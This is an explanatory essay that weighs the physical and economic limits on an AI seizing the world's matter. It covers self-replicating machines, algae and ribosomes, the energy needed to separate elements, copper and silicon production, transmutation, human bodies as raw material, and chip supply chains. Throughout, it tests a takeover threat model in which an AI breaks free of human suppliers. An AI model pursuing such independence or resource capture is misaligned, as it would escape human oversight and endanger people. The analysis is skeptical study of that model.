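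The technical literature favours desktop nanofactories over free-floating replicators. Drexler and Phoenix argued for nanofactories, and the Foresight Institute notes that later studies have stressed their advantages over microscopic self-replicating machines. However, these arguments reflect a manufacturer's needs. A company with electricity and chemical suppliers gains nothing from a machine that forages, but an AI that wanted to stop depending on human suppliers might gain a lot.

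Such an AI could still do without free-floating replicators by connecting nanofactories to mines, furnaces and chemical plants of any size. The claim then depends on the cost of making feedstock, which Phoenix put off estimating until someone had designed a fabricator. Carbon, at least, would be plentiful, since by Freitas's inventory coal contains about ten times as much of it as all living things.

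## What living things show about converting matter

Nobody has designed a free-floating replicator in detail, but microscopic organisms already gather their own materials and copy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They grant that it may seem incredible that a superhuman AI could build microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves, or general-purpose ones that make almost any machine out of the available resources, but they write that such machines "already exist". Algae are the solar-powered factories, and the ribosomes inside them are the general-purpose ones, "universal when it comes to the building blocks of life, at least". The argument is strong on self-copying but, given that qualification, much weaker on converting matter in general.

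### What a ribosome builds

A ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene, three letters at a time. Most triplets stand for one of 20 amino acids. Small carrier molecules bring the amino acids, and each carrier has a section that pairs with a particular triplet. The ribosome joins the matching amino acid to a growing chain and moves on to the next triplet. The finished chain folds into a protein. *Translation factors that keep the ribosome Pro-active* (Feaga, 2026) gives the speed as about 15 amino acids a second. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids, so at that speed one ribosome could make the protein for another in a little over eight minutes.

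Ribosomes can't make quite every protein. Proline, an unusually rigid amino acid, fits badly into the ribosome, which stalls on several prolines in a row unless a helper protein steadies the chain. Even with helpers, the laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that Feaga discusses has no gene that encodes more than eight prolines in a row.

Researchers have added hundreds of amino acids to the 20 that cells normally use, but nearly all are of the same simple type, according to *A Translation-Independent Directed Evolution Strategy to Engineer Aminoacyl-tRNA Synthetases*. Ribosomes can also make some polyesters. But chains with less familiar backbones stay short and are made inefficiently, according to *Strategies for in vitro engineering of the translation machinery*.

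Cells make other materials indirectly, and Yudkowsky and Soares give bone as an example. Ribosomes make proteins that act as enzymes or scaffolding, and together these proteins guide calcium and phosphorus into hard crystals. Plants make wood in a similar way, using enzymes to produce the units of lignin, the polymer that stiffens it. A cell can therefore make any material for which it has suitable enzymes, provided the chemistry can happen inside or beside the cell.

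### What algae take in

Krishnan, Likhogrud and colleagues (2021), in *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth*, studied a marine alga that doubles in about two hours under ideal conditions. The photosynthetic bacterium in *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* doubled in 1.9 hours at 41 °C with 3 per cent carbon dioxide, about 70 times the concentration in ordinary air. Both need only light, water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. They show that something a few thousandths of a millimetre across can collect very dilute materials and copy itself using sunlight.

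Algae grow much more slowly outdoors. At two hours per doubling, a gram would become four kilograms in a day, but Krishnan and colleagues' ponds in Arizona gained an average of 31 grams per square metre per day over four months. The cells shade one another, and once a pond is dense enough to absorb nearly all the light, its growth is limited by its area. I estimate from the energy in dry algae that these ponds stored less than 3 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that fell on them, and they were among the most productive on record.

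Algae turn the matter they take in into more algae. Plants need about 17 elements, several only in traces, and Smalley pointed out that no organism makes steel or silicon crystals. This is partly because freeing silicon, aluminium or titanium from oxygen takes reducing agents so strong that, in a cell, they would react with the water first.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why no animal eats iron ore and grows an iron-plated hide. A snail that lives at hot springs on the floor of the Indian Ocean comes close, with iron sulphide coating the scales on its foot. But the spring water supplies the iron already dissolved, and the coating is a compound of iron, not the metal. Some bacteria get energy from iron minerals in rock, though Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* calls such energy sources highly limited.

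Building a body from simple inputs also takes a lot of machinery. *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny ocean bacterium that lives on light, carbon dioxide and minerals, has about 1,700 genes. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute cut another bacterium down to 473 genes, but it grows only in a broth that supplies many ready-made molecules.

Systems that researchers assemble from separate parts need even more specific inputs. In July 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell that feeds, grows, copies its genes and divides. It can't make ribosomes, so the researchers supply them from *E. coli*, along with lipids and nutrients. Youmshajekian (2026) reports in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* that the cells falter after five generations, by which time only about 30 per cent have a full set of genes.

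In *PURE makes PURE*, Mottaghi and Maerkl (2026) used a cell-free mixture of ribosomes, 36 other proteins and small molecules to make all 36 proteins at once. A new batch made with the purified proteins worked, but the original mixture had produced only 28 micrograms of protein, 8 per cent of the 350 it would need to replace itself. Ribosome preparations often contain traces of the other proteins, so some of the 36 newly made ones may not have worked. Mottaghi and Maerkl call the eventual goal a "universal biochemical constructor", but even a complete version would need prepared small molecules.

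The missing ribosomes are also a hard problem. *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates* describes using the same kind of mixture to produce partly assembled versions of the ribosome's larger half, which has 35 components.

### The scarcest element

An alga in a pond full of carbon will still stop growing when it runs out of phosphorus. The German agricultural scientist Carl Sprengel formulated this principle in the nineteenth century and the chemist Justus von Liebig popularised it, so it is now known as Liebig's law of the minimum. The scarcest element, relative to need, limits growth. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the available amount of element *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the amount in each kilogram of the organism, the most that can grow is

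$$B_{\max} = \min_i \frac{R_i}{q_i}$$

Freitas's calculation of how far sulphur would limit replicators was an application of the same law.

For algae, the usual recipe is the Redfield ratio. The oceanographer Alfred Redfield found that marine plankton contain, on average, about 106 carbon atoms and 16 nitrogen atoms for each phosphorus atom. A carbon atom weighs 12 units and a phosphorus atom 31, so a kilogram of phosphorus can support

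$$\frac{106 \times 12}{31} \approx 41 \text{ kilograms of carbon}$$

in algae, which also need 7.2 kilograms of nitrogen. Typical deep seawater shows how unevenly the elements run out:

| Element | Amount in a tonne of deep seawater | Algal carbon it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 27 g | 27 g |
| Nitrogen | 0.43 g | 2.5 g |
| Phosphorus | 0.07 g | 2.8 g |

Nine-tenths of the carbon would be left over. Nitrogen runs out slightly before phosphorus, but some microbes can take nitrogen from the air, which contains almost no phosphorus. Phosphorus is therefore the stricter limit over long periods, though iron runs out first in parts of the ocean.

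People mine roughly 30 million tonnes of phosphorus a year. Without recycling, that would supply about 220,000 square kilometres of ponds as productive as those in Arizona, an area a little smaller than the United Kingdom. Ocean plankton grow on far less new phosphorus. They fix about 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which takes 1.2 billion tonnes of phosphorus at the Redfield ratio, hundreds of times the usable amount that rivers bring in. They can do this because dead and eaten plankton release their phosphorus, and the next generation takes it up. An AI that accumulated living machines would lose this advantage, because every machine it kept would hold on to its phosphorus.

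But the useful product doesn't have to contain phosphorus. Cells need phosphorus mainly for DNA, RNA and membranes, and fast-growing cells need a lot because they have many ribosomes, which are mostly RNA. Wood is nearly all carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, so a tree can store thousands of carbon atoms for each phosphorus atom. An engineered alga that released oil or cellulose into the water could make far more carbon product per phosphorus atom than the Redfield ratio suggests. Under Liebig's law, the phosphorus supply would still limit the number of algae.

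### Could engineers do better than evolution?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat biology as a lower bound on what is possible. Evolution accumulates small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful, or at least harmless, when they appear. A design that needs several new parts at once will hardly ever evolve, however good it would be. Their example is an arm that positions atoms, which is useless until complete, so its absence from nature is poor evidence that nobody could build one.

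Proteins hold their folded shapes mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Weak forces suit evolution, because a small change to a protein often leaves it working slightly differently instead of not at all. An engineer doesn't need that tolerance and can use stronger materials. Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell is essentially a diamond or corundum pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre wide. By his calculations, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural red cells of the same volume, but nobody has built one.

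The general point that engineers can outdo biology is convincing. Aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can, and an ordinary solar panel would capture a much larger share of the sunlight than the Arizona ponds did. But aircraft and solar panels don't reproduce, and they depend on a worldwide industry for their parts. The organisms that copy themselves from air and seawater are made of weak, watery material. Yudkowsky and Soares need one machine that outperforms biology and also copies itself. They propose to get there in stages, with ribosomes making proteins that make stronger and more precise tools. This is Drexler's old route. It breaks no physical law, but biology doesn't show that anyone can complete it.

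Weak materials are also easier to take apart and reuse, an advantage that the comparison with diamond leaves out. A protein unfolds easily, so enzymes can reach its chain and cut it into reusable amino acids within hours. This is much of the reason other living things can convert flesh so easily. Recovering the carbon from a diamond machine would be far harder.

### Plants against industry

Plants and algae add about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which makes more than 200 billion tonnes of dry matter. People extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, nearly half of it sand, gravel and other minerals used mostly in construction. Photosynthesis therefore produces roughly twice as much by weight, without mines or supply chains. It stores energy at a rate of about 130 terawatts, more than six times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

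The comparison favours plants less once it includes what they produce. Nearly all plant matter consists of a handful of light elements, and most of it rots or gets eaten within a few years. Photosynthesis also needs a lot of space. Burning the algae from the Arizona ponds in a power station would generate about 3 watts of electricity per square metre of pond, while solar panels in the same place would average nearly 60 watts in those months. An AI that could get solar panels would have little reason to grow algae for power.

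### Organisms as industrial machines

Biotechnology offers a middle route between molecular manufacturing and conventional industry, because engineers can start with living cells, which already copy themselves, and change what they make. Genetically engineered bacteria and yeast produce nearly all of the world's insulin, and mining companies use naturally occurring bacteria to dissolve copper out of low-grade ore. Krishnan and colleagues inserted new genes into their alga, but only about 25 usable colonies grew from every 100 million cells, and those took 14 days to appear. An AI could run thousands of such experiments at once, but each round would still take two weeks, even with an alga that doubles in two hours.

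Some writers on AI and economic growth have proposed using engineered animals as the workforce. Their plan starts with 1,000 insects about the size of fruit flies, weighing a milligram each, that double in number every two days. After 50 doublings, or 100 days, they would weigh a billion tonnes. They would then merge into ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each, through something like the metamorphosis that turns a maggot into a fly. The robots would build ordinary mines and factories under an AI's remote control.

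The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out feed. If the insects needed two kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth, about as much as farmed crickets do, the last doubling alone would take a billion tonnes of feed in two days, about a third of the world's annual grain harvest. Slower growth at the end would make the feed easier to supply, and an AI could settle for far fewer robots.

The merging is the weaker part of the plan. Metamorphosis rebuilds one insect, and there is no known case of millions of animals combining into a single working body. Larger animals also breed much more slowly than flies, and that may be hard to engineer around. Faults in an engineered organism may take months to show. Advocates expect accurate simulations to replace most of the testing, but no existing simulation can predict a whole animal from its DNA.

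Controlling the animals looks more feasible. Sasha Rayshubskiy's team at the Rowland Institute at Harvard used genetic changes and visual or smell cues to steer swarms of living fruit flies along set routes (“fly microbots” paper, *PNAS*, 2025). The flies could haul objects nearly as heavy as themselves.

Around 1915, American farms had about 25 million horses and mules, and growing their feed took roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. The animals bred their own replacements, but the steel for their ploughs and harnesses came from blast furnaces. Engineered animals would likewise need mines and smelters to supply the metal for their tools and the silicon for the AI's chips.

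## The energy cost of separating elements from mixed matter

Extracting a usable element from rock, air or flesh takes energy to separate it from the substances around it. Its atoms are usually bonded to others, often oxygen, and breaking those bonds also takes energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for each step. The minimum for separation is surprisingly small, but real mines and factories use from ten to many thousands of times that amount.

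### The least work that unmixing takes

Imagine a membrane that lets only carbon dioxide through, with ordinary air on one side and pure carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure on the other. Carbon dioxide makes up 427 molecules in every million in the air, so it exerts only 0.000427 of the air's pressure. To collect it, a pump has to compress it from that pressure to a full atmosphere. If the pump works infinitely slowly and at constant temperature, compressing one mole from a fraction *x* of the final pressure takes

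$$W = RT \ln\frac{1}{x}$$

where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 25 °C, *RT* is 2.48 kilojoules per mole. The logarithm of 1/0.000427 is 7.76, so the minimum is 19.2 kilojoules per mole, or 0.44 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of carbon dioxide. The formula also works for atoms scattered at random through a liquid or a solid, with *x* as their share of all the atoms.

Because of the logarithm, dilution matters little to a perfect machine. An element that is ten times as dilute costs only 5.7 kilojoules per mole more. The formula gives the cost of taking a small part of what is there. Taking most of it costs slightly more, because the remainder becomes more dilute. Separating a mixture completely into all its components takes, per mole of mixture,

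$$W = -RT \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$$

*Earth resources* (Skinner 1979) lists nine elements that make up 99 per cent of the continental crust, led by oxygen (45 per cent by weight), silicon (27) and aluminium (8). If their atoms were mixed at random, sorting a kilogram of average crust into pure elements would take at least 0.14 MJ. Breaking the bonds between the oxygen and the other eight elements would take at least 13 MJ, about the heat from half a kilogram of coal. Even a perfect machine would therefore use about 99 per cent of its energy to break bonds.

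### Copper, carbon dioxide and silicon

| Megajoules per kilogram of product | Least work to unmix | Least energy to break bonds | What industry uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper from average rock | 0.45 | about 2 | 37, starting from ore |
| Carbon dioxide from air | 0.44 | none | 5 to 9 |
| Silicon from silica | almost none if the silica is pure | 30 | about 75, then about 200 to purify it |

Average rock contains roughly 30 grams of copper per tonne, or one atom in 100,000, and nobody mines such rock for copper. The ore mined in Chile, the largest producer, is some 200 times richer. Cochilco's *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025), a survey by the state copper commission, reports that operations producing 98 per cent of the country's 5.5 million tonnes of copper used 199,452 terajoules, or about 37 MJ per kilogram. This excludes the energy used to smelt the ore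 concentrate that Chile exports.

For carbon dioxide, the review *Solar Air-to-Fuel Technologies for a Circular Carbon Economy* (2026) estimates that current systems use 11 to 20 times the minimum energy. Most published estimates come from laboratories and models because companies release little data from working plants. *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews* (Van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues, 2025) reports one exception, the Orca plant run by the Swiss company Climeworks. Orca was meant to remove 3,000 tonnes a year but removed 487 in 2022 and 1,000 in 2023. Occidental Petroleum's much larger plant in Texas was due to start in late 2024, but *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026* (Hiar, August 2026) reports that it will now open at the end of 2026.

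Silicon is the opposite case, because breaking bonds accounts for most of the minimum energy. In silica, every silicon atom is bonded to oxygen, and freeing a kilogram of silicon takes at least 30 MJ. A furnace uses about 43 MJ of electricity, and the carbon that removes the oxygen would release about another 30 MJ if burned. The total is within a factor of three of the minimum. Furnace silicon is about 99 per cent pure, and the theoretical minimum for removing the remaining impurities is 0.005 MJ per kilogram. Efficient refineries use around 200 MJ, or 40,000 times as much.

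### Where the rest of the energy goes

The formulas depend only on the state of the matter before and after separation. They assume that the machine uses no energy on unwanted matter and has unlimited time.

Copper ore illustrates how unwanted matter adds to the energy needed for separation. The copper is concentrated in grains of copper minerals, and separating these grains from the others takes almost no work in theory. But the grains are embedded in solid rock. In the typical open pit that Skinner describes, miners remove 2.5 tonnes of waste to reach each tonne of ore. If the ore is 0.7 per cent copper and the plant recovers 80 per cent of it, miners move about 625 kilograms of ore and waste for each kilogram of copper.

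In Chile's copper mining industry, open pits use 42 per cent of the energy, mostly as diesel. Another 29 per cent goes to concentrators, which grind the ore to powder and use bubbles to float the copper minerals away from the rest. Cochilco's *Proyección de consumo de energía eléctrica de la minería del cobre chilena* (2026) puts the electricity used in concentrating at 12.5 MJ per kilogram of copper in large mines. By common estimates, only about one per cent of the energy a grinding mill uses creates new rock surface, and nearly all the rest becomes heat.

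Air needs no grinding, but each kilogram of carbon dioxide in it is mixed with about 1,500 kilograms of other gases. A plant that captured a million tonnes a year, taking three-quarters of the carbon dioxide from air moving at 1.5 metres a second, would need an intake of 38,000 square metres. Any method that has to treat all of that air is impractical. Freezing out the carbon dioxide, for instance, means cooling the other gases too, which requires removing about 50 MJ of heat per kilogram of carbon dioxide.

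Separating matter quickly also takes more energy. When the wanted molecules are rare, a plant can capture them quickly only with a chemical that binds them strongly, which makes them hard to release. One method uses lime, which turns into calcium carbonate as it absorbs carbon dioxide. Driving the gas off again takes a temperature of 900 °C and at least 4 MJ per kilogram of carbon dioxide, nine times the minimum needed for the separation. The lime releases this heat when it absorbs more carbon dioxide, but it does so outdoors, where the heat only warms the air. Silicon refineries also waste heat. They slowly deposit pure silicon from a gas onto glowing rods, which radiate heat to the reactor's cooled walls for days.

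### Price and dilution

Real plants have to handle the unwanted matter, so extracting the same amount of a substance from a source ten times as dilute costs them roughly ten times as much. In 1959 the chemical engineer Thomas Sherwood plotted the prices of various substances against their dilution in their sources. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to a straight line, with price rising in proportion to dilution. Copper and gold still fit this pattern fairly well. Gold ore is about 5,000 times as dilute as copper ore, and gold costs more than 10,000 times as much per kilogram.

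House, Baclig and colleagues (2011), in *Economic and energetic analysis of capturing CO2 from ambient air*, used the plot and the record of plants that remove trace gases to argue that others had underestimated the cost of capturing carbon dioxide from air. They expected capture to take more than 9 MJ of work per kilogram and to cost around $1,000 a tonne. A review by the US National Academies objected that their estimate did not describe any specific technology. That objection is fair when estimating the cost of a particular plant, but Orca's troubles suggest that their pessimism was reasonable for early plants.

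The Sherwood plot covers so many powers of ten that a price ten times too high still looks close to the line. It also includes only substances that people buy, so it leaves out anything too dilute to be worth extracting at the price buyers would pay. And the cost of processing a kilogram depends heavily on the material. At $10 a kilogram for copper, a kilogram of 0.7 per cent ore contains about 7 cents' worth of the metal. If air cost that much to process, carbon dioxide would cost over $100 a kilogram, a hundred times the estimate from House and colleagues. The plot is a decent guide to the cost of digging up and grinding rock, but it is of little use for predicting the cost of a new way of handling matter.

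### The mineralogical barrier

Miners can usually exploit poorer ore by processing more of it. Skinner argued that for scarce metals this works only down to a certain grade, below which the energy needed to extract the metal jumps. He called this jump the mineralogical barrier.

Atoms of a scarce element can take the places of other atoms of similar size and charge in common minerals. Lead, for example, replaces potassium in feldspar and mica. Some rocks contain 20 times the average amount of lead but no lead minerals. Scarce metals form separate minerals only under unusual conditions, often where hot water has circulated through the top few kilometres of the crust. Skinner estimated that ore minerals hold only 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of the crust's stock of any scarce metal. To extract the rest, miners would have to break down the common minerals.

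Nobody had done this for copper, so Skinner based his energy estimate on calculations for extracting aluminium from clay. He applied them to biotite, a dark mica that holds much of the copper in ordinary rock.

| Copper content of the rock | Energy if copper is in sulphide grains (MJ/kg) | Energy if copper is inside biotite (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 120 | 850 |
| 0.1% | 580 | 5,700 |
| 0.01% | 5,400 | 56,000 |

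Sulphide ores contain at least about 0.1 per cent copper, and large bodies of ordinary rock contain less than that. Once miners finished the last sulphide ore, the energy needed to produce a kilogram of copper would therefore rise from about 580 MJ to at least 5,700 MJ. The same method gives about 190,000 MJ per kilogram for average rock, the energy in six or seven tonnes of coal.

That number is shaky because the clay in the original calculation was 15.9 per cent aluminium, while the biotite in average rock would hold less than 0.01 per cent copper. The method also attributes all the energy to the copper, although breaking down biotite would free iron, magnesium, aluminium and potassium too. An AI with a use for all of them could spread the energy over a much larger output. The process would take about 5,600 MJ per tonne of rock, less than half the 13,000 MJ needed to reduce that rock to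 pure elements.

There are ways around the barrier. Skinner pointed to nodules on the deep-sea floor, some of which contain 1.5 per cent copper, though he doubted that most scarce metals have a similar stopgap. The barrier does not apply to abundant metals such as iron and aluminium. Aluminium can already replace copper in many cables, since at the same thickness it conducts 61 per cent as well and weighs a third as much.

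Skinner expected the world to reach the limits of some metals during the twenty-first century. Philibert and Arndt (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* that known copper deposits have kept growing and can meet expected demand with only slightly poorer ore, and that better technology has prevented any major rise in the energy needed. The Chilean figures count against the last point, since the industry's energy use rose by 54 per cent between 2010 and 2024 while its output rose by 1.6 per cent. Cochilco attributes this to deeper pits, harder rock, poorer ore and the pumping of seawater to mines high in the desert.

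Philibert and Arndt's argument holds up better over a longer period. Counting the fuel burned to generate electricity, as Skinner did, Chile used about 76 MJ per kilogram in 2024. This is almost exactly the figure he gave for mining and concentrating copper, from calculations published in 1974. Fifty years of better machinery seem to have roughly offset the decline in ore grade. But all of this mining takes place on the easy side of the barrier, so it can't show how high the barrier is.

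### What better sorting could save

In the sorting devices described in *Nanosystems*, a molecule releases energy when it binds in a pocket, and pushing it out takes energy. If the machinery used the released energy to help push molecules out, it could in principle come close to the minimum energy needed for separation. Present-day air-capture plants instead heat and cool a whole bed of material. *Intrinsic direct air capture*, a 2025 paper, derives an upper limit on how much carbon dioxide any such bed can capture per unit of energy, similar to the Carnot limit for heat engines.

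At Drexler's guess of five or ten times the theoretical minimum, a chemical processor would use 2.2 to 4.4 MJ per kilogram of carbon dioxide. Van der Spek and colleagues think that conventional plants may eventually reach 3 to 5 MJ. If both are right, molecular machinery would save little energy, though it might make the plant smaller or cheaper. The savings could be very large in purifying silicon, because current methods use far more energy than the theoretical minimum.

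A sorter can't reduce the energy needed to break bonds, however. Even with perfect equipment, producing silicon would still take 30 MJ per kilogram, so the furnace stage could improve by a factor of two or three at most. Sorters can also capture only the atoms that reach them. Atoms in seawater or air can do so, but those in solid rock can't until something grinds or dissolves the rock. In principle, a machine could take biotite apart, remove the copper and recover most of the energy by putting the other atoms back together as biotite, but nobody has designed one.

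### Making one element from another

Sorting can only supply elements that are already in the mixture. Making an element takes nuclear reactions, which can be a poor method of manufacture. When physicists turned lead into gold, each gold nucleus lasted a tiny fraction of a second before it hit the equipment and broke apart, according to CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC*.

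Neutrons are more promising because they carry no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025), in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, simulated a fusion reactor surrounded by a layer of mercury. Fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, produces very fast neutrons. When one of these strikes a nucleus of mercury-198, it can knock out another neutron and leave mercury-197, which decays into ordinary gold with a half-life of 64 hours. Most neutrons in a fission reactor are far too slow to do this.

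In the simulation, a reactor producing one gigawatt of heat makes about two tonnes of gold a year. That is 16 million MJ of fusion heat per kilogram, compared with a few hundred thousand for mining. But the heat can still generate electricity, and such a reactor needs extra neutrons anyway to make its own tritium, so the gold is almost a by-product. *Self-subsidizing Mercury Remediation with Fusion Reactors* (2026) extends the idea to chains of several reactions and suggests that gold could triple a plant's revenue. Neither scheme has been tested outside computer simulations. The three designers of the first scheme all work for the company Marathon Fusion.

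Even if it works, the method is a special case, because mercury-198 is one step away from gold, makes up 10 per cent of natural mercury, and turns into a metal worth over $100,000 a kilogram. If a reactor could make one atom of copper per fusion from an equally convenient isotope, a kilogram would take 27 million MJ of heat, about 140 times as much as extracting it from average rock by Skinner's method. All the energy humanity uses in a year would yield about 24,000 tonnes of copper this way, less than a thousandth of the world's annual consumption. An AI that ran short of copper would do better to dig through ordinary rock or redesign its machines to need less.

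### The human body as raw material

A 70-kilogram adult contains about 43 kilograms of oxygen, 16 of carbon, 7 of hydrogen, nearly 2 of nitrogen, 1 of calcium and 0.7 of phosphorus. The other elements together weigh less than a kilogram. A human body is a very poor ore for most metals. Its 4 grams of iron are 0.006 per cent of its weight, while average rock is 5.8 per cent iron, a thousand times as much. Average rock is also about 30 times as rich in copper.

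Phosphorus is the main exception, since its concentration in the human body is about ten times that in average rock. But phosphate ore is more than ten times richer in phosphorus than the body, and all living people together contain only about 4 million tonnes, as much as is mined in seven weeks.

That leaves carbon, but all living people hold less than 0.1 billion tonnes of it, while the air holds roughly 900 billion. Burning fossil fuels adds as much carbon to the air every three or four days as all those people contain. The body's carbon is easier to use, though, because most of it is in fat and protein, while carbon in the air is fully bonded to oxygen. To get the same 16 kilograms of carbon from the air, a plant would have to capture 59 kilograms of carbon dioxide, at 5 to 9 MJ per kilogram, and then use at least 530 MJ to split it. A body would therefore save an AI about 1,000 MJ, or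 280 kilowatt-hours. A square metre of solar panels in Arizona would generate that in less than a year.

The saving almost disappears if the AI can get coal, since 20 to 25 kilograms of coal contains as much carbon as a human body. The body is also worth about as much as that coal when used as fuel. Drying it would take about 100 MJ, and burning the dry remains would release around 800 MJ, as much as 25 kilograms of coal can provide. That much coal costs about $3 at recent prices, and the AI would have to subtract the cost of collecting the body from that $3.

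## Scarce elements and the making of computer chips

Whatever its final goal, an AI would probably want more compute, meaning the capacity to carry out calculations and the hardware that provides it. Compute today depends on silicon, the most common element in rock after oxygen. The chip industry buys about 15,000 tonnes of silicon wafers a year, which is as much silicon as a cube of granite 26 metres on a side contains. Chips are scarce mainly because they are hard to make, and to a much lesser extent because some other ingredients are in short supply.

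### From quartz to a data centre

Chip makers need silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. They control how silicon conducts electricity by adding traces of boron, phosphorus or arsenic, sometimes only one atom for every 50 million of silicon, so even slight contamination would spoil the effect.

To make wafers, a manufacturer melts the purified silicon in a quartz crucible and slowly pulls a single crystal out of the melt. The crucible dissolves a little during use, so the quartz must be exceptionally pure too. Quartz makes up about an eighth of the Earth's crust, but most of the quartz pure enough for crucibles comes from around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where a hurricane stopped the mines for several weeks in 2024.

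Chip makers then build the circuits by adding, patterning and etching one thin layer after another, in about a thousand steps over two or three months. Most of the rarer elements are added at this stage. Tungsten connects the transistors to the copper wiring, and linings of tantalum and cobalt stop the copper atoms from drifting. A film of hafnium oxide insulates the gate that switches each transistor, and some transistors contain germanium. Other elements are used in manufacturing but don't end up in the chip. Neon is the main gas in many lithography lasers, helium carries heat away from the wafer, and yttrium oxide protects the walls of etching chambers from corrosive gases.

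A chip contains tiny amounts of material. The processor in the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, covers about eight square centimetres and contains 1.5 grams of silicon and roughly a hundredth of a gram of copper. A hafnium oxide film two nanometres thick over the whole processor would contain 13 millionths of a gram of hafnium. Even if the factory wasted 99 per cent of its hafnium, a tonne would be enough for 750 million processors.

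The equipment around the chip uses far more metal than the chip itself. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that a standard server contains about a kilogram of copper. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (2026) attributes nearly all the metal depletion from making an AI graphics card to base parts such as the heat sink and circuit board, and hardly any to the processor or memory. A former technology chief at the capacitor maker Yageo told Argus, a commodity news service, that the boards that house H100 cards use up to 25 tantalum capacitors.

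Data centres need still more copper for cables, transformers and cooling, commonly estimated at around 30 tonnes per megawatt. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so its share of the building's copper is about 40 kilograms, or four million times what is in the processor.

### What "scarce" means

Geologists measure the supply of an element in several ways. Crustal abundance is its average share of the rock in the Earth's crust. Resources are concentrations that miners can extract at a profit now or might be able to in the future, and reserves are the part that would be profitable to extract today. Production is the amount miners extract in a year.

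These measures differ enormously for copper. The continental crust contains roughly 600 trillion tonnes. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), an annual summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), lists identified resources of 1.5 billion tonnes, undiscovered resources estimated at 3.5 billion tonnes, reserves of 980 million tonnes, and mine production of 23 million tonnes in 2025.

Copper reserves are like the stock in a warehouse, which mining companies replenish when it pays to explore. Dividing reserves by annual production gives 43 years, which people often mistake for the time until copper runs out. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since extracted more than twice that amount, and reserves have more than tripled.

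The table compares copper with gallium and helium, two materials that chip makers worry about. The gallium and helium figures come from the USGS summaries *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) and *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026).

| | Resources | Reserves | Production in 2025 | Resources as years of production | Largest producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 5 billion tonnes, including undiscovered | 980 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes | about 220 | Chile, 23% |
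| Gallium | over 1 million tonnes, in bauxite alone | no estimate | 900 tonnes | over 1,100 | China, 99% |
| Helium | 40 billion cubic metres | over 12 billion cubic metres, without Qatar | 190 million cubic metres | about 210 | United States, 43% |

Gallium is the least scarce of the three by the measure in the next-to-last column, but its supply is the easiest for a single government to cut.

### Gallium

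Data centres use gallium, a soft metal, mainly in power converters and in the lasers that link servers. Average rock contains about 17 grams of gallium per tonne, more than half as much as copper, yet people produce about 25,000 times as much copper. Gallium rarely forms ores of its own because it replaces aluminium in common minerals. Bauxite, the main aluminium ore, averages only 50 grams of gallium per tonne, too little to mine for gallium alone.

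Producers therefore recover most gallium while refining bauxite:

1. The refinery dissolves crushed bauxite in hot caustic soda.
2. Most of the dissolved aluminium settles out as a solid, and the refinery reuses the liquid on more bauxite.
3. Gallium stays in the liquid and builds up with each round.
4. Some of the liquid passes over a resin that binds gallium, and acid then washes the gallium off.
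5. An electric current deposits it as metal about 99.99 per cent pure, which another plant has to purify further before anyone can use it in electronics.

The roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year contain more than 20,000 tonnes of gallium. Gallium output was about 4 per cent of that, and most refineries don't try to recover any because it is worth so little compared with aluminium. At $580 a kilogram, the average price US importers paid in 2025, the world's gallium output that year was worth about half a billion dollars, while the new aluminium was worth nearly $200 billion. No company would refine more bauxite just to get more gallium. A high price can still persuade refineries to install recovery equipment, but that takes time, and the owners have to believe the price will last.

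Chinese plants produced 900 tonnes of gallium in 2025 and could have produced 1,600. By Schnebele's estimates, plants elsewhere could have produced about 120 tonnes but made only nine. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016, and Ukraine probably stopped in 2022. The United States used 19 tonnes in 2025, so the unused capacity outside China could in principle have met its demand more than five times over.

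China began to require export licences for gallium in August 2023, and the price in China rose from $240 a kilogram that June to $420 by October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). In December 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States. The ban made gallium more expensive for Americans but did not stop them from getting it. US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11 tonnes to 25, at prices about 30 per cent higher. Some of that metal presumably came from China by way of other countries.

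### Controls and shortages in late 2026

China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. A year later it extended the suspension only to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension also covers germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Sales to US military users are still banned, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

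Germanium has the same weakness as gallium. It comes mostly from the residues of zinc processing, and S&P Global's *Market Report Germanium* (2026) explains that zinc producers have little reason to spend money recovering it when they could produce more zinc. China has more than 90 per cent of the refining capacity and banned exports to Japan in January 2026.

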